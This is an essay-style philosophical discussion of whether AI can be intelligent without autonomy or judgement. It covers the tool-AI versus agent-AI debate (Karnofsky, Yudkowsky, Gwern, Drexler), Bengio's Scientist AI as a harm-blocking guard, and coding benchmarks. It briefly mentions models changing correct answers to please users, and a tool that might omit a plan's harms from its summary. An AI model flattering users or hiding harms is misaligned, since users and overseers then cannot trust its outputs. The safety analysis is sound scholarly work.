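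How autonomous a machine seems also depends on what we compare it with. Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, discusses "self-driving laboratories", in which an AI system designs chemistry experiments and a robot carries them out. These laboratories seem autonomous compared with ordinary laboratory equipment, because they form hypotheses and test them. They seem more like highly automated equipment when compared with a chemist, because they can run only the experiments the robot's arm can perform, and people have often decided in advance how they will form hypotheses. Van Lier leaves open which description is better.

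Moral autonomy is governing oneself by principles one could reject. Dumouchel says that a moral obligation binds people without determining what they do, so only someone who could have acted immorally can act morally. He thinks that machines programmed with ethical rules fail this condition because they have to follow the rules. That was truer of programs in which engineers wrote out every rule than it is of language models, which learn how to behave from examples and sometimes break the rules their makers set. But a model can break a rule without rejecting it, just as a child can forget to take off her muddy shoes without deciding that the rule about shoes is wrong.

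Acting without instructions and governing oneself by principles are different kinds of autonomy, and a person or machine can have one with very little of the other. A monk under a vow of obedience may follow instructions all day, but he governs himself by a principle that he could renounce. A robotic lawnmower has only the first kind, since it can work all afternoon without instructions but has no principles.

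### The argument from autonomy

The argument that tools are not intelligent has two premises:

1. Intelligence shows itself only in the pursuit of goals of one's own.
2. A tool has no goals of its own.

If both claims are true, no tool is intelligent. The second is true by definition if "tool" is used in its full sense, so the conclusion depends on the first.

The first premise may appeal to people partly because of a weaker idea, that intelligent things work by themselves. But operational autonomy is not enough for intelligence. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and it spread across the early internet without anyone directing it. The worm had more operational autonomy than most software of its day, but it could not judge when to stop, and it reinfected the same computers so many times that they slowed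 severely.

Operational autonomy does not seem necessary for intelligence either. Suppose a prisoner can do nothing but answer questions that her guards push under the cell door. She translates letters, solves chess problems and finds the mistake in a contract. Nobody would think she became less intelligent when the door closed. A route planner has even less freedom, since it only answers requests for directions. But if it finds a way round a flooded bridge that a taxi driver would have missed, it does something intelligent in at least one modest sense.

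Someone who accepts the first premise can answer both examples. The prisoner still has goals of her own and would pursue them if the guards let her out. The route planner has no goals, but perhaps it only calculates and isn't intelligent. A better test of the premise would be someone who is clearly intelligent but sets no goals.

Some neurological patients come close to this. In *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (1984), Laplane and colleagues described three people with damage deep in the brain. Left alone, the patients did almost nothing, but they became active again when prompted, and their intellectual capacity was normal. The comparison is imperfect because they had pursued goals for many years before they fell ill and may have kept some wishes they no longer acted on. Still, they could solve a problem that a doctor gave them, although they had stopped setting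 problems for themselves.

We can also test whether adding a goal makes a program intelligent. Suppose a fault in training leaves a chess program with a preference for keeping its queen in the corner. Nobody chose this goal, and it doesn't serve the user or the maker, so in one sense it is the program's own. The program now plays worse. It would be strange to say that the fault has made it intelligent, or that an identical program without the fault is less intelligent because it only tries to win.

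A goal may be somebody's own only if they care about the result, wherever the goal came from. Dumouchel draws a line of this kind between the tiger, which needs the food it hunts, and the lawnmower, which has no stake in the lawn. This difference is a reason to think that the tiger has interests, and perhaps that we owe it something, but it doesn't explain why caring about an answer should make the answer more intelligent. Surgeons often avoid operating on their own children because caring too much can make them operate less well.

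The first premise may still seem obvious because every intelligent creature we knew before computers had goals of its own. Chai and Railton suggest that even the earliest living agents had to find food and avoid danger, and that they learned about their surroundings by acting. What they learned improved their actions, and over time agents evolved that could solve more kinds of problems in more kinds of places. If this is right, goals were part of how intelligence arose in nature. Intelligence might still be possible without them, just as aeroplanes fly without muscles even though flight evolved in animals that have them.

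### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who with Sanders proposed the criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, almost reverses the argument from autonomy. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argues that AI systems are agents but are not intelligent, and writes that "we have liberated agency from intelligence". He counts ChatGPT as a new form of agency because it can learn to give better answers, whereas a wave can knock over a sandcastle but cannot learn to do it better. He thinks ChatGPT does this without understanding anything.

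His main reason is that language models work statistically on the form of a text, whereas people work with its meaning. He still held this view in an interview with Public Seminar (2025), where he illustrated it with a million-piece jigsaw puzzle of Raphael's painting *The School of Athens*. A machine assembles the puzzle seeing only the backs of the pieces, which are all white, because it has learned which shapes fit together. Someone watching might think it knows that the blue pieces are sky. He also compared AI to a dishwasher, which washes a plate in a completely different way from a person, though you can't tell from the clean plate which of them washed it.

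In 2023 Floridi also pointed out that the models made obvious factual mistakes, invented references when they had no answer, struggled with simple mathematics and sometimes missed trivial inferences. He asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter and called its answer idiotic. The models' best work reminded him of work by lazy students who take a little from each of a dozen references and add nothing.

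The evidence about mathematics and inference is now out of date. In July 2025 an OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, at gold-medal level. Asher (2025) noted on a mathematics forum that the model had about as long to think as the contestants and used no internet, code or other tools. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of these problems as fully solved and a further 27 per cent as solved in special cases. For 42 per cent there is a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

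One of the checked proofs concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that a quantity called the real part is one half for all the zeros that matter. The model proved that it is never above 7/8 for any of them. Until then, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in an ever-narrowing sliver along the edge of the region where they could lie. OpenAI soon withdrew three other proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

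The zeta paper is more than a lazy student's work. It presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, but it also proves a new sieve, a technique for counting numbers such as primes, and human mathematicians combine old methods too. The paper does not answer Floridi's points about factual mistakes and invented references. A computer can check a proof in Lean, but it can't check most chatbot answers in the same way, and a model that is very good at number theory might still make up a source.

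Floridi's main reason does not depend on the failures, and it may even apply well to mathematics. Lean accepts a proof if each line follows from earlier ones by permitted rules, whatever the symbols mean. Floridi could say that the model has fitted many white jigsaw pieces together. But if somebody assembled a million-piece jigsaw face down, we would be more impressed than if they had used the picture. The puzzle shows that someone can find a solution without seeing what it depicts, but not that finding it takes no intelligence.

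The dishwasher comparison has a similar problem. A dishwasher does wash the dishes, though differently from a person, so the comparison supports calling AI intelligent if intelligence depends on what gets done. It supports Floridi if intelligence depends on how it is done, but he then has to explain why understanding must be part of it. In *Can artificial agents act?*, Striano makes the related point that whether solving problems counts as intelligence depends on whether one's definition also requires understanding.

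Floridi is entitled to that stricter definition, and Block's lookup machine shows why someone might want a definition of intelligence to include a condition on the inner process. The mistakes models made in 2023 also gave people who define intelligence by performance a reason to agree with him. As models stop making those mistakes, his case will persuade only those who already think intelligence requires understanding.

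### Van Lier's reply

Van Lier objects that language models do not produce meaningful text by themselves. A user has to write a suitable prompt, recognise whether the answer makes sense and ask for corrections. Van Lier borrows the idea of collaborative agency from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who applies it to automated cars and weapons that work under human supervision. On this view, the user and the model together form one agent, with the user in charge. The user understands the text, so the agent that produces it has some intelligence.

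This is a fair description of how most people used ChatGPT in 2023, but it doesn't refute Floridi. A blind man can cross a road safely with a sighted friend guiding him, but that doesn't mean he can see. Van Lier accepts that the model alone can generate text without understanding it. Floridi could agree with everything van Lier says about the user and model together and still hold that the model contributes agency and the user contributes intelligence.

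The user's share has also shrunk. When OpenAI (2026) attempted ten research problems from a set called First Proof in February, its staff still interacted with the models by hand. For the October manuscripts, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model mostly received a single prompt per problem. People still have to choose the problems and read the proofs, but a supervisor does the same for a gifted student, and nobody credits the supervisor with all the understanding. Van Lier limited the claim to the models of the time, so this counts less against van Lier than against anyone who repeats the argument today.

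Van Lier's second objection is that Floridi uses "agent" too loosely. Floridi and Sanders remark that on a very broad definition, where an agent is anything that changes its environment, a person is no different from an earthquake. Van Lier borrows an idea from the philosopher Helen Steward and prefers to call something an agent only if things can be "up to" it. A hungry animal has to eat, but it is up to the animal when it eats, which way it goes and how fast it chews. Its behaviour follows stable patterns, but it can always depart from them.

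It is unclear whether anything is up to a language model in this sense. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Van Lier suggests that the probabilities might supply the stable pattern, and the randomness the freedom to depart from it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that such variation amounts to choice. That seems right about the randomness. If you toss a coin to decide between soup and salad, the toss is the part of the decision that isn't up to you. But the objection doesn't apply to the rest of the process. A model that tries induction and switches to another method when induction fails would do so even if the software always picked the most likely word.

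### Karnofsky's tool AI

According to a different argument, autonomy and intelligence are connected in practice, because even if an intelligent tool is possible, anyone who wants a very intelligent system will have to build an agent. This became a serious dispute in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised researchers who worried that a highly intelligent AI would pursue its goals at humanity's expense. He thought they had overlooked the obvious alternative of building a tool.

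Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes for distance and traffic and displays the best. If the user dislikes that route, they can ask for another, and the software has no goal that would lead it to trick them into accepting the first. Karnofsky described two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, such as the chance of arriving on time. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool only explains the calculation to the user. Since programmers can nearly always separate the two steps, he expected that even a system with general intelligence could run in tool mode, and that it would be extremely useful and much safer that way.

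Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the researchers Karnofsky was criticising, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). People can check a route at a glance because they know what makes a route good. A plan for curing a disease might have thousands of consequences, and the tool would have to select a few to show. To select well, it would need a model of what people care about, and building one was among the problems Karnofsky hoped to avoid. Suppose the best-scoring plan cures the disease but also poisons the rivers. If the tool's model leaves out the fact that people care about rivers, its summary may mention only the cure.

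Yudkowsky's reply shows that displaying a plan is not enough to make it safe, but it doesn't show that a tool must be less intelligent than an agent. A tool that understood human concerns well enough to write a good summary would, if anything, be more intelligent than the one Karnofsky first described. In a 2011 discussion with Karnofsky, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn raised a more practical difficulty, asking whether one could turn a tool into an agent just by adding a loop that kept consulting it and acted on its answers. Karnofsky thought one probably could.

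### Why agents might win

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will abandon tools even if tools are safer. The first reason is economic. Suppose that software takes 90 minutes to prepare an order and a manager takes 10 minutes to approve it. Removing the manager would save only a tenth of the time. If engineers then make the software ten times faster, it needs 9 minutes and the manager still needs 10. Removing the manager would now save more than half of the remaining time, which is more than any further improvement to the software could save. In general, if a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time, improving everything else can never make the process more than 1/*h* times as fast. A firm therefore gains more from removing people as its software improves.

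People may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to look for blunders. Later, players chose between moves suggested by several programs. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

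Gwern's second reason is that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from and what to compute. A guessing game shows how much this can matter. You have to find a whole number from 1 to 100 by asking only whether it is above a number you pick. To be sure of finding it, you need 99 questions if you write them all beforehand, but only seven if you choose each one after hearing the last reply, because each reply can halve the remaining possibilities. Medical researchers gain in the same way when they check results during a trial and stop once the answer is clear.

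Chai and Railton give the example of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it improved as they removed human input. It could try a move that no expert would have recommended and see whether it worked. Chai and Railton conclude that every action is also an experiment, since the result may contradict what the agent expected.

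Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided that the agent has learned when acting helps. An agent could choose to take no action except answering questions, and it would then be a tool. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the best agent is much better, or that any advantage remains after counting the cost of training the agent.

The guessing game also gives Karnofsky some support. A tool could calculate the best next question, display it and wait for a person to ask it, and it would still need only seven questions. Each question has to depend on the previous reply, but a tool can manage that if someone relays the questions and replies. The drawback is delay, which is Gwern's economic argument again. When learning takes millions of rounds, as AlphaZero's did, nobody could relay them all, so in practice the system has to act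 for itself. But AlphaZero needed that agency for training, and the finished program can work as a tool that suggests a move whenever someone asks.

Gwern's list of useful actions begins with those internal to a program, such as a neural network choosing which part of a picture to examine closely or how long to compute before it answers. By this definition, a route planner that looks at main roads before side streets would also have some agency. If agency is defined this broadly, more intelligence plausibly needs more of it. But the safety dispute was about whether a system should send emails or move money, and a system can choose its own computations without being able to do either.

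### Services and a scientist that does not act

Two later proposals aim for intelligence without a general-purpose agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could use many AI services, each with a bounded task, instead of building one system that can do everything. For a bridge design, one service might survey the ground, another calculate the loads and a third look for flaws, while engineers choose between the designs. Each service would stop when its task was done. Drexler thought that services could also develop new services, which could speed up AI research without any single system having long-term goals of its own.

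Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues went further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), proposing a "Scientist AI" with two main parts. One generates theories to explain the available data. The other uses those theories to answer questions and attaches a probability to each answer. If you asked whether a drug lowers blood pressure, it might put the chance at 80 per cent, but it would not have the goal of running a trial or pleasing you. Bengio and his colleagues also wanted to use it as a guard. Before an AI agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the software would block the action if that probability was too high.

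Gwern's economic argument applies to both proposals. A firm that lets one agent order the steel and book the crane will finish sooner than a firm whose engineers pass each result from one service to the next. Drexler and Bengio can accept this, because they claim that the systems they propose could be highly intelligent, not that every customer would prefer them. Laws can also require people to use the slower method, as they do in aviation and medicine.

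### How the predictions fared

Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. Chai and Railton cite an IBM and Morning Consult survey of 1,000 people who develop AI for businesses, 99 per cent of whom were exploring or developing AI agents. The public uses agents too. Bryson, in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, writes that people who have built such systems can "only gape in horror" as ordinary users let unvalidated ones control their passwords and credit cards. Companies mostly build these products as Tallinn foresaw, by putting a loop around a model. The two steps were easy to join because, as Karnofsky said, they are easy to separate.

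The popularity of agents does not show that agency made them more intelligent, since people may buy an agent simply to avoid doing the work themselves. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems? (2025)* suggests that language models offer an "agentic facade" that users find intuitive, and that concentrating on them might lead researchers to neglect other kinds of intelligent system.

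The October manuscripts are better evidence about intelligence, and they support Karnofsky in one respect. Leech and colleagues report that each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, perhaps $100 to $1,000 worth, which rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents used before. If we judge by its purpose, the model was working in tool mode, because it received a problem and produced a manuscript for people to read. It solved problems that had defeated specialists without needing a bank account, a body or a long-running project in the world.

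The comparison has limits. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372, or roughly 9 per cent, and nobody has published a matched trial of an agent on the same list. The result about the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more computing. OpenAI has released the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much guidance the others contained. Mathematics also suits a system that doesn't act in the world, because a model can test an idea about prime numbers by reasoning alone. It couldn't find out that way whether a new drug damages the liver.

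The manuscripts only partly support Drexler and Bengio. The model resembles one of Drexler's services in that it solves a stated problem and stops, but he expected much of the breadth to come from combining services, and this single model solved problems across most areas of mathematics. Nothing in the release suggests that OpenAI trained the model to weigh theories as Bengio proposes. The results do make it harder to argue that high intelligence requires acting in the outside world. They are much weaker evidence against Gwern's claim about inner actions, because a model that works on a problem for hours makes many choices about what to compute.

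### Whether long reasoning is autonomy

Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took between one and twenty million tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. Even one million tokens is more text than *War and Peace*. If nobody stepped in during that work, the model had operational autonomy by any ordinary standard, even though it worked only with text.

Running for a long time without help can't be the reason by itself. A computer that searches for large prime numbers may run for weeks without help, but its programmers have decided what it will do at every step. A model working on an open problem runs for less time but has more to decide, including which special case to try, whether a promising lemma is worth the effort and when to give up on an approach.

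Like Dumouchel's lawnmower, the model works only in an environment that people prepared for it, with a clearly stated problem and standard of success, and it might be as helpless outside as a mower in a wood. But the makers of a lawnmower know what a finished lawn looks like and roughly how the machine will get there, whereas nobody knew how to solve these problems, and in some cases nobody knew whether the statement was true. About a fifth of the results are counterexamples, which show that a general claim is false. The task was narrow, but the model's makers could not have worked out in advance everything it would need to consider.

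None of this amounts to moral autonomy. A proof gives no evidence about whether the system that wrote it has principles or could reject one. It also does not show that the model had goals of its own, beyond the intermediate ones it adopted to reach a goal somebody else had set.

The argument that a tool can't be intelligent because it lacks autonomy contains some truth. A pupil who finishes a proof only because the teacher supplies every step has not solved the problem, and we give the pupil more credit as the hints become fewer. Credit for intelligence therefore depends on how much of the work someone did themselves, regardless of who set the problem. But if we call this autonomy, a tool can have it too, and the argument loses its force.

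Mathematicians, however, admire one another for choosing good problems as well as for solving them. The model worked through a list it had not drawn up. AI systems have begun to do some of the choosing too, since Leech and colleagues measure the results against an AI ranking of the 500 most important open problems. There is no formula for deciding which questions deserve years of effort, and two excellent mathematicians may disagree about which ones do for their whole careers.

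## Judgement as the test of intelligence

Deciding which problem deserves ten years' work takes judgement, which many people think separates real intelligence from calculation. But judgement covers several abilities, and machines are much better at some than at others.

### Applying rules, reading them and making them

Dumouchel distinguishes three things people mean by judging. Suppose a nurse runs a hospital ward where visitors must leave at eight o'clock.

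- Applying a rule: at eight she looks at the clock and asks the visitors to go.
- Knowing whether a rule applies: a man who came to mend the radiator is still there at a quarter past, and she has to decide whether he is a visitor.
- Finding a new rule in a case that breaks the old ones: one night she lets a woman stay with her confused elderly husband, who sleeps properly for the first time in a week. The nurse sees that the wife was part of his care, and the ward starts letting such relatives stay.

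Kant called judgement "determining" when we apply a rule we already have to a case, and "reflecting" when we start from the case and have to look for the rule. The nurse's decisions about the clock and the radiator man are determining, and her decision about the wife is reflecting. Dumouchel describes reflecting judgement as Kant's aesthetic judgement, because people can recognise a great painting that breaks every rule they know and then treat it as a model.

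Dumouchel finds the same thing in law, where a precedent can change the rule it was meant to fall under. In 1932 Britain's highest court considered a woman who said she had fallen ill after finding a snail in her ginger beer. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone, and on the usual view at the time the manufacturer owed her nothing. The court held that manufacturers owe a duty of care to whoever finally drinks the product. Most cases that break a rule give no reason to change it, and the difficulty, as Dumouchel says, is to see that something contradicts the rule without dismissing it as a mistake.

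Machines have long applied rules well. A ticket barrier checks thousands of tickets a day and seldom gets one wrong. So if a lack of judgement shows that machines aren't intelligent, they must fail either at knowing when a rule applies or at finding new rules.

### Rules for applying rules

The nurse might try to avoid judgement by adding a second rule, that a visitor is anyone who has come to see a patient. This lets the radiator man stay, but it makes the surgeon a visitor. A third rule exempts staff on duty, and then someone has to decide whether a volunteer who reads to patients is on duty. Each new rule contains words that somebody must apply to cases. If applying a rule always required another rule, nobody could ever finish applying the first one. People do apply rules, so at some point they must apply one without consulting another. Dumouchel concludes that judging always happens at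 least partly outside the rules.

This is a good argument, but it doesn't show that machines can't judge because they only follow rules. If the regress stopped machines from judging, it would also stop a pocket calculator from adding, since the calculator has no rule for how to apply the rules of addition. It doesn't need one because its circuits are arranged so that pressing the keys produces the sum. The regress ends in a mechanism, and in people it presumably ends in something similar, such as the habit or trained perception that lets an experienced nurse see straight away that the radiator man isn't a visitor.

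The argument shows that judging can't consist entirely of consulting explicit rules. This was a serious problem for early AI researchers who tried to write down everything a program needed to know as a list of statements. A trained network doesn't have this problem, because nobody gives a language model a definition of "visitor" to look up. Training adjusts the model's parameters until it uses the word roughly as people do.

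Each step inside a network is arithmetic, but that doesn't mean the network follows rules about which visitors can stay. The rules of arithmetic only cover operations on numbers. Similarly, the cells in the nurse's brain obey the laws of chemistry, but we don't conclude that she consults those laws when she decides who can stay.

A machine that ends the regress may still judge badly. If a network learned from a hospital where every workman wore a yellow jacket, it might let anyone in a yellow jacket stay all night. We therefore need evidence beyond the regress argument to tell whether a network judges well.

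### Dumouchel's verdict in 2019

Dumouchel wrote in 2019 that the artificial systems of the day could not judge without a rule. He was thinking largely of programs that sorted job applications or welfare claims. Besides the regress, he argued that such a program could get better at its task but could not gain a different point of view on it. People can, he thought, because there are many of them, who see the world from different places and contradict one another. He took this idea from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who called it the human condition of plurality. As with machines that have interests, he believed people might be able to build systems that could change their own minds but did not want to build them.

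This was a reasonable description of a program that scored job applicants in 2019, but it doesn't fit language models. They learn from text in which millions of people disagree. They can argue the landlord's side of a contract and then the tenant's. They often change an answer when someone points out a mistake, though they sometimes also change a right answer to please the user.

Dumouchel's worry about uniformity has held up better. If a thousand employers use the same model to read applications, a candidate it undervalues may be rejected by all of them, whereas a thousand human readers would probably include a few who recognised her ability. That is a reason not to use one judge everywhere, but it doesn't show that the model can't judge, because a single human examiner marking every exam script in the country would cause the same problem.

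### Smith's argument

The best-known argument that AI lacks judgement comes from the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith. He made it in a book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and more briefly in *What’s Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for Scientific American. Smith contrasts judgement with "reckoning", which is calculation, however powerful, without commitment to the world it is about. His argument has three premises:

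1. Genuine intelligence requires judgement.
2. Judgement requires holding one's representations answerable to the world and caring about what is at stake.
3. Computers only reckon, so they do neither.

If these are all true, no computer we have is genuinely intelligent.

Smith uses a cup of coffee to explain what it means to be answerable to the world. If the cup in front of him seemed to jump two inches into the air by itself, he would not believe it, because cups don't do that. He would suspect that he had blinked, that somebody had knocked the desk or that an earthquake had started, and he would try to find the mistake. Sometimes the mistake is in the categories. A doctor whose patients keep fitting neither of two diagnoses may have to consider that there are really three diseases. Smith calls dividing the world into objects and properties "registering" it, and he thinks someone with judgement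 is always ready to register it differently.

The demand that a system care comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who complained that computers don't "give a damn". Smith adopts the phrase and says that the system must be vulnerable to real threats. His reason seems to be that people who don't care whether their picture of the world is right won't bother to correct it.

Smith also asks why we leave small children with adults. A child left in charge who lets something terrible happen may protest that he did everything he was told, but no list of instructions can include everything that matters. This is the rule regress again, and Smith's emphasis on caring suggests that caring is what ends it. A babysitter who cares about the baby will shut an open window even if the parents never mentioned windows.

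To support the third premise, Smith compares two generations of AI. Early programs reasoned in many steps about a few strongly connected things. Later networks take shallower steps across an enormous number of weak connections, which lets them keep detail that rigid categories lose. Smith thinks this is why they work so much better. But in his view, both only manipulate the representations they receive, without attending to the world those representations describe.

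That premise was easier to accept in 2019. An image classifier took in a photograph and put out a label, and it had no way to look again. A coding agent now writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries something else, which at least looks like letting the world correct its expectations. Smith's defenders can say that an error message is just more symbols, but that doesn't settle what matters, which is whether the system treats those symbols as evidence about something else. The light that reaches your eye is also just a signal, and you use it to find out about the cup.

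The first premise is weaker than it looks, because Smith describes reckoning and judgement as two kinds of intelligence in the abstract of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute. If reckoning is a kind of intelligence, a system that only reckons is intelligent in one way but not in the other. On that reading, "genuine" refers to the kind Smith values more, and his argument doesn't support the claim that AI isn't intelligent at all.

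The same abstract also makes ethical commitment part of judgement, which seems too strict a requirement for intelligence. A swindler who cheats widows out of their savings may read each victim accurately, notice when a story isn't working and improvise a better one. He has no real ethical commitment, but he is certainly intelligent. The requirement would be more plausible if Smith dropped ethics and kept the rest. The swindler does care how things stand in the world, because he needs to know whether his victims believe him.

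### Whether people meet the standard

Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that Smith's conception of judgement is highly idealised, because it requires open-minded deliberation and a commitment to the truth and to acting responsibly. A housing official who turns down an application because approving it would mean filling in another form shows none of these qualities. The official is still intelligent, so intelligence cannot require this kind of judgement in every decision.

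Smith says only that people have judgement "at their best", and he offers it as a standard to aim for. Dumouchel, who expected a similar objection, replies that people can at least tell good judgements from bad ones, argue about which are which, and take the best as examples. In 2019 he could add that artificial systems did not discuss judgements in this way, but chatbots now do. A chatbot that reads the official's decision will probably discuss at length whether it was hasty or unfair. Perhaps the chatbot doesn't mean what it says, but then Dumouchel would need to appeal to something other than the ability to discuss judgements.

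Judging people by their best raises a further difficulty. If judging well on a good day is enough to make someone intelligent, we should look at what machines do on a good day too. It would be unfair to compare a wise judge's best ruling with a chatbot's silliest answer.

Pamuk also points out that ideas of intelligence have changed before. In the eighteenth century, people admired astronomers and mathematicians who could do enormous sums in their heads, and the Marquis de Condorcet thought calculation was the basis of all thinking. Once machines could calculate, people began to call calculation mindless. In the 1920s, fourteen experts defined intelligence in terms of abstract thinking, problem-solving, adapting to new surroundings and learning, and AI systems now do all of these to an impressive degree. We should be a little suspicious of a definition that requires whatever machines can't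 yet do, though it may still be right. Perhaps people took quick arithmetic as a sign of intelligence because in humans it often came with other abilities, and then learned from calculators that it need not.

Pamuk allows that Smith's ideal may be a suitable standard for intelligence. The stronger objection is to Smith's conclusion about where to use AI. Smith holds that we should use a system without genuine intelligence only if we are prepared to take responsibility for every category, inference and piece of data it relies on. Pamuk thinks we should instead compare how often people and machines make mistakes at a task, and how bad the results are. If software sends ambulances to the right house more reliably than a tired dispatcher does, patients are better off with the software, even though the dispatcher cares deeply about them and the software does not.

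Smith doesn't say how to tell which tasks need judgement. Pamuk suggests borrowing an answer from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who thinks people develop judgement by considering one another's points of view as citizens. Political decisions would then need judgement, while reckoning would be enough for technical ones. This distinction is hard to apply because people often disagree about which decisions are political, and settling that takes judgement too. An engineer may think the timing of traffic lights is a technical matter until parents at a primary school complain that their children can't cross in time.

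### Mitchell's defence

The year after Smith died, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell defended him in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a talk to a symposium in his honour. Smith had written that nobody working on AI had even begun to wrestle with what building judgement would involve. Mitchell says this "remains true today". AI has since won gold medals in mathematics competitions, written complex computer code and conversed fluently, but she counts these as achievements of reckoning.

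One of her reasons is that language models receive the world "on a silver platter". People have already divided it into cups, debts and thunderstorms and written about them, and the models learn from what they wrote. Smith thought dividing up the world was the most important work intelligence does, so on his view the models have not done it.

Mitchell also borrows an image from a paper by Deb Raji and others. In a *Sesame Street* storybook, Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, sorted into rooms. At the end he opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Mitchell says that however much an AI system learns from, something is always left out, and AI can't yet deal with it reliably. Finally, she thinks chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have none, because they have no self for which anything is at stake.

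The point about the silver platter proves less than Mitchell needs. Children also get most of their concepts, such as Thursday, from other people, but they correct those concepts themselves. A child who calls every four-legged animal a dog narrows the category after meeting a few cats. If models can't correct an inherited category that doesn't fit, that is a real weakness, but inheriting the category isn't.

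Her point about "everything else" is a testable prediction about how well AI systems will cope with new situations. She offers her point about the self as her own view, and no test score could settle it directly.

Smith's notion of judgement combines performance, which is deciding well in cases that nobody foresaw, with commitment, which is caring whether one has got things right and what happens as a result. People can have either without much of the other. A bored magistrate may still reach wise decisions, and a devoted father may panic and do the wrong thing when his daughter swallows a coin.

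### Deciding well in unforeseen cases

Some of the most useful evidence about performance comes from open-source software, where anyone can propose changes. A project's maintainers decide whether to merge each change into the official version. Automatic tests can show that a change works, but the maintainers also want to know whether it fits the rest of the program and whether somebody will regret it in two years.

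Code that passes automatic tests can still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the software. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real software problems. All the changes had passed the automatic tests, but maintainers would reject roughly half of them, a result that METR adjusted for variation in the maintainers' own judgement. METR does not conclude that the agents face a fundamental limit, because they had no chance to respond to comments as a human developer would. The agents also date from between mid-2024 and late 2025, so the newest is about a year old.

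A newer benchmark, presented by Lu, Pan and colleagues in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), tests whether a maintainer would merge what a model wrote. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October with harder tasks. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, contrasts its tasks with one from another benchmark, where the task prompt spells out almost everything. The model has to write a faster copy of an existing software library, and the prompt lists which features to leave out and requires the copy to be at least 5,000 times as fast.

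FrontierCode prompts are less explicit. More than twenty maintainers each spent over forty hours on every task they built, and their marking criteria include things a model should work out from the request and the existing code. For example, a prompt may report a bug in one place when the same bug exists in similar code nearby. Suppose a shopkeeper complains that her website charges the wrong tax to customers in France, and the page for Germany has the same mistake. A programmer who repairs only the French page has done exactly what she asked, but her German customers are still charged the wrong tax. The programmer has to judge what the instruction covers, much as the nurse has to judge whether her rule covers the radiator man.

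In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0, the best in Anthropic's comparison. The score is a weighted total of the marking criteria, not the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge. A solution gets zero if it fails any criterion that the maintainers consider essential, even if it does nearly everything else right. A model can also lose marks on a change that a maintainer would accept.

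The scores that Cognition published at the launch show how much the models differ:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Only about ten points separate these models on the older version, but nearly twenty-eight do on the newer one. The wider gap could reflect differences in judgement, since Cognition put more emphasis in the newer version on requirements that the prompt leaves out. It could also reflect the larger tasks. The maintainers' own solutions change 67 per cent more files on average, and some models may have trouble navigating a large program.

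FrontierCode can test judgement even though the maintainers wrote down criteria for a good answer, because each set of criteria applies to only one task, and an expert wrote it after studying that task for days. Similarly, a teacher can write a marking scheme for a particular essay on *Macbeth* without being able to write general instructions for a good essay on whatever topic comes up.

The results suggest that the best models can often work out what an instruction leaves unsaid, but still miss a lot that an experienced maintainer would expect. That makes it hard to say that machines can't judge at all. If this kind of judgement makes something intelligent, AI systems have some intelligence, and Claude Opus 5.5 has more of it than Kimi K3, at least in software.

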